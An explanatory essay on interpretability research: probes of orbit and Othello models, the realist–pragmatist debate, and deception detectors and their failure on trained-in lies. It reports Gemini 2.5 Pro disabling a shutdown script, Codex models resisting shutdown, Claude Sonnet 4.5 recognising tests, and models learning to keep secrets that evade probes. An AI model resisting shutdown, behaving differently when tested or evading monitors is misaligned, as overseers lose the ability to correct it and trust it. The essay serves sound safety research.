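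In another of their tasks, a walker starts at the first of five positions and moves along them. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A researcher gives each position a random label of 0 or 1 and trains a copy of the model on some labelled walks. If the model keeps track of position, the copy should give these two walks the same label. If the model keeps track only of the number of moves, the copy may give them different labels.

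For orbits, the probe works as follows:

1. Create 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a different simple function of the Newtonian state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each data set.
3. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Compare the result with a reference model that receives the true state as its input.

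If the transformer used the Newtonian state, it would treat two orbits as similar whenever the reference model did. Instead, it often made different predictions for orbits with very similar states and similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

This probe has the advantage of needing no alignment map, since it assumes nothing about where or how the network stores the state. But a network can score low even if training taught it something about the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.703 for giving matching boards the same label, compared with 0.708 for an untrained one. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart. Yet with further training it learned to say which player had more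 pieces with 95.6% accuracy, while the untrained transformer reached only 75.4%. The game records had therefore taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

The Othello models seem to have learned as much about the board as their original task required. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

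### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict force directly. When they trained it on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

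Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because the search could combine sines, cosines and exponentials freely. Even if the transformer's errors had followed no pattern, the search would probably have returned a strange new formula for each sample. The simple method succeeded, so the examples contained enough information to find the law, but that method received the masses and velocities, which the transformer had to infer.

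Failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the law, either. In 2025 the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. The models' estimates for the other moments were mostly poor, even though their training text had included plenty of physics. A model can evidently have access to Newton's law and not apply it to unlabelled numbers. The orbit model's failure is still good evidence that it had no representation of force it could easily reuse.

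### Training that brings out Newton or Kepler

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to training choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model began with no information about which intervals were next to each other. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that this is too imprecise to calculate the distances on which the force depends.

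They trained new transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when a model predicted many steps ahead, and sometimes the predicted path ran into the sun. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the orbits accurate, but what the model represented internally depended on how many past positions it received as input.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
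|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the model with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. A researcher choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worse representation of force.

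There is a mathematical reason why two positions should favour Newton. For a short time step Δt, his laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Any network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two has therefore, in effect, found the acceleration. Even a table of memorised answers would contain it in this sense. So the R² of 0.999 shows that the training made the force available, but is weaker evidence that the network calculates it as Newton did.

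The new experiments were also easier because the sun had the same gravitational pull in every orbit, so the models never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues used linear probes instead of repeating the fine-tuning test that the earlier model had failed. Their results still show that transformers can represent the force accurately with suitable training. A 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but with a different kind of network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

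It would be easy to test further the claim that the other model fits ellipses by suddenly pushing the planet onto a new orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should keep making errors until the positions from before the push are no longer among those 100. A model that relied on the latest positions and the force would recover almost at once.

### Changing what should matter

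Researchers tested both models on new data from much the same source as the old data, either other participants in the same experiments or other solar systems from the same simulation. Such tests cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout the source, such as one that relies on a habit common to most participants or on the fact that every orbit is an ellipse. To reveal such a shortcut, researchers have to ask for something it does not supply, as Vafa and colleagues did with force, or change something that affects the proposed mechanism but not the shortcut.

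Liu and Ding tried to do this by replacing the instructions, but such a test also needs a known right answer. Physicists can calculate the force on a planet, but nobody had measured what people would do after reading a command to choose J in the middle of a task about trees. A fairer test would change the goal halfway through an experiment, for example by telling participants to lose as many points as possible from then on. Most people would presumably start choosing the options they had been avoiding. If Centaur predicted this switch from the new instruction alone, patterns in their earlier choices could not explain its success.

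The comparison would also need people and Centaur to do the same task. Orr and colleagues point out that many participants in the original experiments saw pictures or had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur received a written description. They suggest giving people the text version as well. If people chose differently when they read about coloured shapes than when they saw them, the two versions would probably involve different mental processes. Centaur could then predict the original choices without carrying out the process that produced them.

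## Whether useful predictions are enough

Someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next month can use Kepler's ellipses and ignore Newton's theory of gravity. Interpretability researchers could take the same attitude to language models. If a circuit or a probe lets them predict what a model will do and correct its mistakes, they might not care whether it describes the model's actual mechanism. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a good fit shows that an account is correct, because an account only has to be useful and several incompatible accounts may be useful.

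### Explanations as tools

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar view of science in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. He argued that a theory can succeed without being entirely true, as long as it is right about what people can observe. On this view, a physicist can accept a theory of electrons because it correctly predicts every instrument reading, yet stay neutral about whether electrons exist.

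Van Fraassen's standard requires a theory to fit everything observable, including events that nobody will ever observe, so a good score on one set of prompts would not meet it. Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so the results of interventions are observable too. An account that predicts the outputs but gets those results wrong would also fail.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites van Fraassen to support its pragmatic view that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. A researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once those choices are made, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. Someone who wants to forecast a model's answers and someone who wants to change them may need different explanations. Both still need controls, since a method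 can look useful but do no better on a trained network than on a random one.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a more practical version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks a safety goal, finds a task on current models that can serve as a proxy for that goal, and judges methods by how well they do on the task.

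The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This did not require a full account of how the model recognises tests.

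But they did need to know something about the direction. If it also carried information related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. The 8% is a good guide to how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if the direction does roughly what it is labelled as doing.

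### What realists want from a mechanism

Realists think a network runs a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. They argue that an account's usefulness on tested cases is no reason to trust it on new ones. Two accounts that fit the tested cases equally well can make opposite predictions about new cases, and researchers have found many such competing accounts in small networks.

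Pragmatists can reply that people often rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and its record with earlier patients gave them good reason to expect it to help the next one. That reason is weaker for a patient who differs from the earlier ones, and doctors who don't know how the drug works will find it hard to tell which differences matter.

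Even a correct account of one model's mechanism may be wrong about another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. Strong attention to the previous token usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but the heads' positions in the network varied much more than this timing. Studying only one run could not have revealed that difference.

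Both sides want accurate predictions and need evidence about how widely an account applies. They disagree about whether a method's success on known cases can justify relying on it in unfamiliar ones when nobody knows why it worked.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest a position between the two in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that a detector can generalise only if something consistent happens whenever a model deceives, but that this could be a side effect of the deception. For example, people tend to be more stressed when they lie, and interrogators can use this even though it is possible to lie calmly. A detector for language models would therefore need a reliable sign of deception but wouldn't need a complete account of it.

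A model's deceptions may have no internal sign in common. A chess program can often make the same kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because each move comes from a separate search. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, a probe trained on some of them might fail to detect the others.

### How lie detectors do on new kinds of lies

Probes for deception are a good test of the pragmatic view because researchers judge them mainly by whether they work. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they reached 70–80% accuracy on larger models and over 90% on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

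Boxo and colleagues then removed the direction a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that probe's direction. The researchers also acknowledge that asking a model for a wrong argument may not produce real deception.

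Other studies have tested detectors on less familiar material. Most report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest response. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What changed between the two tests | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from history to geography or science | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The data set, with the system prompt still determining whether the model lied | 1.00 | 0.99 |
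| The kind of lie, from instructed lies to roleplay | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The kind of lie, from half of the types to the other half | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| The cause of the lie, from a prompt to training | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The perfect result in the first row comes from *Rift* (2026), which tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12 facts per subject. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template used to produce the lies. This is a reasonable concern because Boxo and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing on a Qwen model of the same size.

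The next two rows come from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Its probes were trained on identical honest and deceptive answers, where only the system prompt determined which were deceptive. They transferred almost perfectly to another data set where this was also true, but did much worse on roleplay, where the deception was in the answer itself. A different team's probe had scored 0.96 on the same roleplay test with Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps because larger models represent truth more clearly.

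The fourth row shows that the problem also occurs with detectors other than linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer whether they had lied. Training on false claims of being unable to do a text-character task helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

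More varied training data can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on several styles of deceptive text and reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Hopkins and colleagues saw no such gain from combining data sets. Whatever a detector relies on may survive a change in style but not a change in the kind of lie.

The last row of the table is the most important for safety, because a dangerous model might have learned to lie during training without being told to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, detection was generally better in more capable models. But when the researchers trained two of these models to keep secrets, the typical balanced accuracy of an established probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52.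 Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Part of the fall came from the cut-off for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests. A second probe, which read the model's activations as it answered a question about whether it had lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When a prompt told the model to keep one of the same secrets, the second probe scored 0.85, while the first was still close to guessing. Training therefore seems to have weakened the second probe, but the first already struggled with this kind of secret.

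A pragmatist could respond by using each detector only for the kinds of lies on which it has worked. That is sensible, but researchers had to test the detectors on new kinds of lies to find those limits, which were not apparent from the early success, and they cannot test kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Knowing what the model believes

Even the scores in these tests are uncertain, because an evaluator has to know that the model believes something else before labeling its answer a lie. A false answer may just be a mistake or a habit learned in training. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice but may not be trying to make her believe anything.

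Roleplay makes this harder. In a widely used honesty test called MASK, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if writing a story. When researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini's statement to the president contradicted the facts in the prompt, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

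A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it may have actually believed it was Qwen, in which case it was not lying when it said so.

Cooney and colleagues tried to create clearer cases. They trained some models to believe that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, such a model would use feminine word forms. On new tasks of this kind, the models showed the intended belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. This is fairly good evidence of a belief, because the tasks never asked about gender directly.

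To show that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which already requires a way to detect the lie. They can therefore only build test cases from lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues mostly looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82, far above the probes, but the researchers acknowledge that their selection of cases favoured the language model.

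A poor score can therefore mean that the detector is bad or that the labels are wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter changed. Asking the model about itself is also an unreliable check. In a LessWrong summary of their work, also called *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to things such as hidden goals on 17–27% of questions.

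Pragmatists can talk about beliefs without identifying a mechanism. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that this assumption predicts its behaviour. But checking such predictions requires testing the model in a wide range of situations, and different beliefs may predict the same behaviour in all of them.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

Judging methods by their usefulness is easier to justify when researchers know the right answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE features with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. The researchers expected SAE features to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because each feature should represent a meaningful concept.

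To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the result on separate test data. Adding them did not help on average, even when data was scarce or unbalanced. SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression when data was mislabelled, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

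How often SAE probes beat simpler methods depended heavily on how strong those methods were. SAE probes that read only the last token beat them on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6% of a smaller set of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% once the simpler methods could also use the whole text. Reporting only the 19.6% would have exaggerated the SAE probes' advantage.

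A readable label can mislead even when it fits a test almost perfectly. One feature separated English texts that mentioned a living room from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was only 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. The feature's label did not indicate this limit.

These results don't show that SAE features are wrong, since even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly. But they do show how much SAEs help with a practical task, which reconstruction scores did not. The DeepMind team had predicted that SAE probes would generalize better to unfamiliar data. After this and other disappointing results, it gave SAEs a lower priority. It still considers them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, which researchers can then check in other ways.

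### Local fixes and general assurance

For some uses, a method only has to work in the case at hand. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had fixed the failure and found good evidence for its cause without studying the model's activations. However, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the same explanation may not cover them.

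An imperfect detector can also help people decide what to check. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 71% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag about 71 lies and 999 honest answers. Only about 6.6% of the flagged answers would be lies, but that is 66 times the rate among all answers, which could save a reviewer a lot of time.

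Using the same detector to show that a model is honest is much riskier. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85, the same as Cooney and colleagues' first probe on prompted lies. If an answer has a 50% chance of being honest before the test, that chance rises to 77% when the detector doesn't flag it. But at a balanced accuracy of 0.52, the figure for trained lies, a detector with the same false alarm rate would catch only 5% of lies, and the chance would rise from 50% to just 51%. Someone who didn't know which kind of lie to expect wouldn't know which accuracy figure to use.

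Cooney and colleagues call these two ambitions the weak hope and the strong hope. They consider the weak hope, that detectors can contribute to a wider audit, plausible. The strong hope is that detectors can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, which they conclude is far out of reach for current methods. They recommend contests in which one team trains models to evade detection and another tries to catch them. Such contests would expose more weaknesses, but would still cover only the strategies the first team found.

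To trust a detector beyond its tests, researchers need a reason to expect the sign it relies on to appear in new situations. Smith and colleagues described one such reason in 2025. Models at the time struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their plans, so a monitor could look for those plans in their written reasoning. This also implies that the monitor could fail once models can plan a deception without writing it down.
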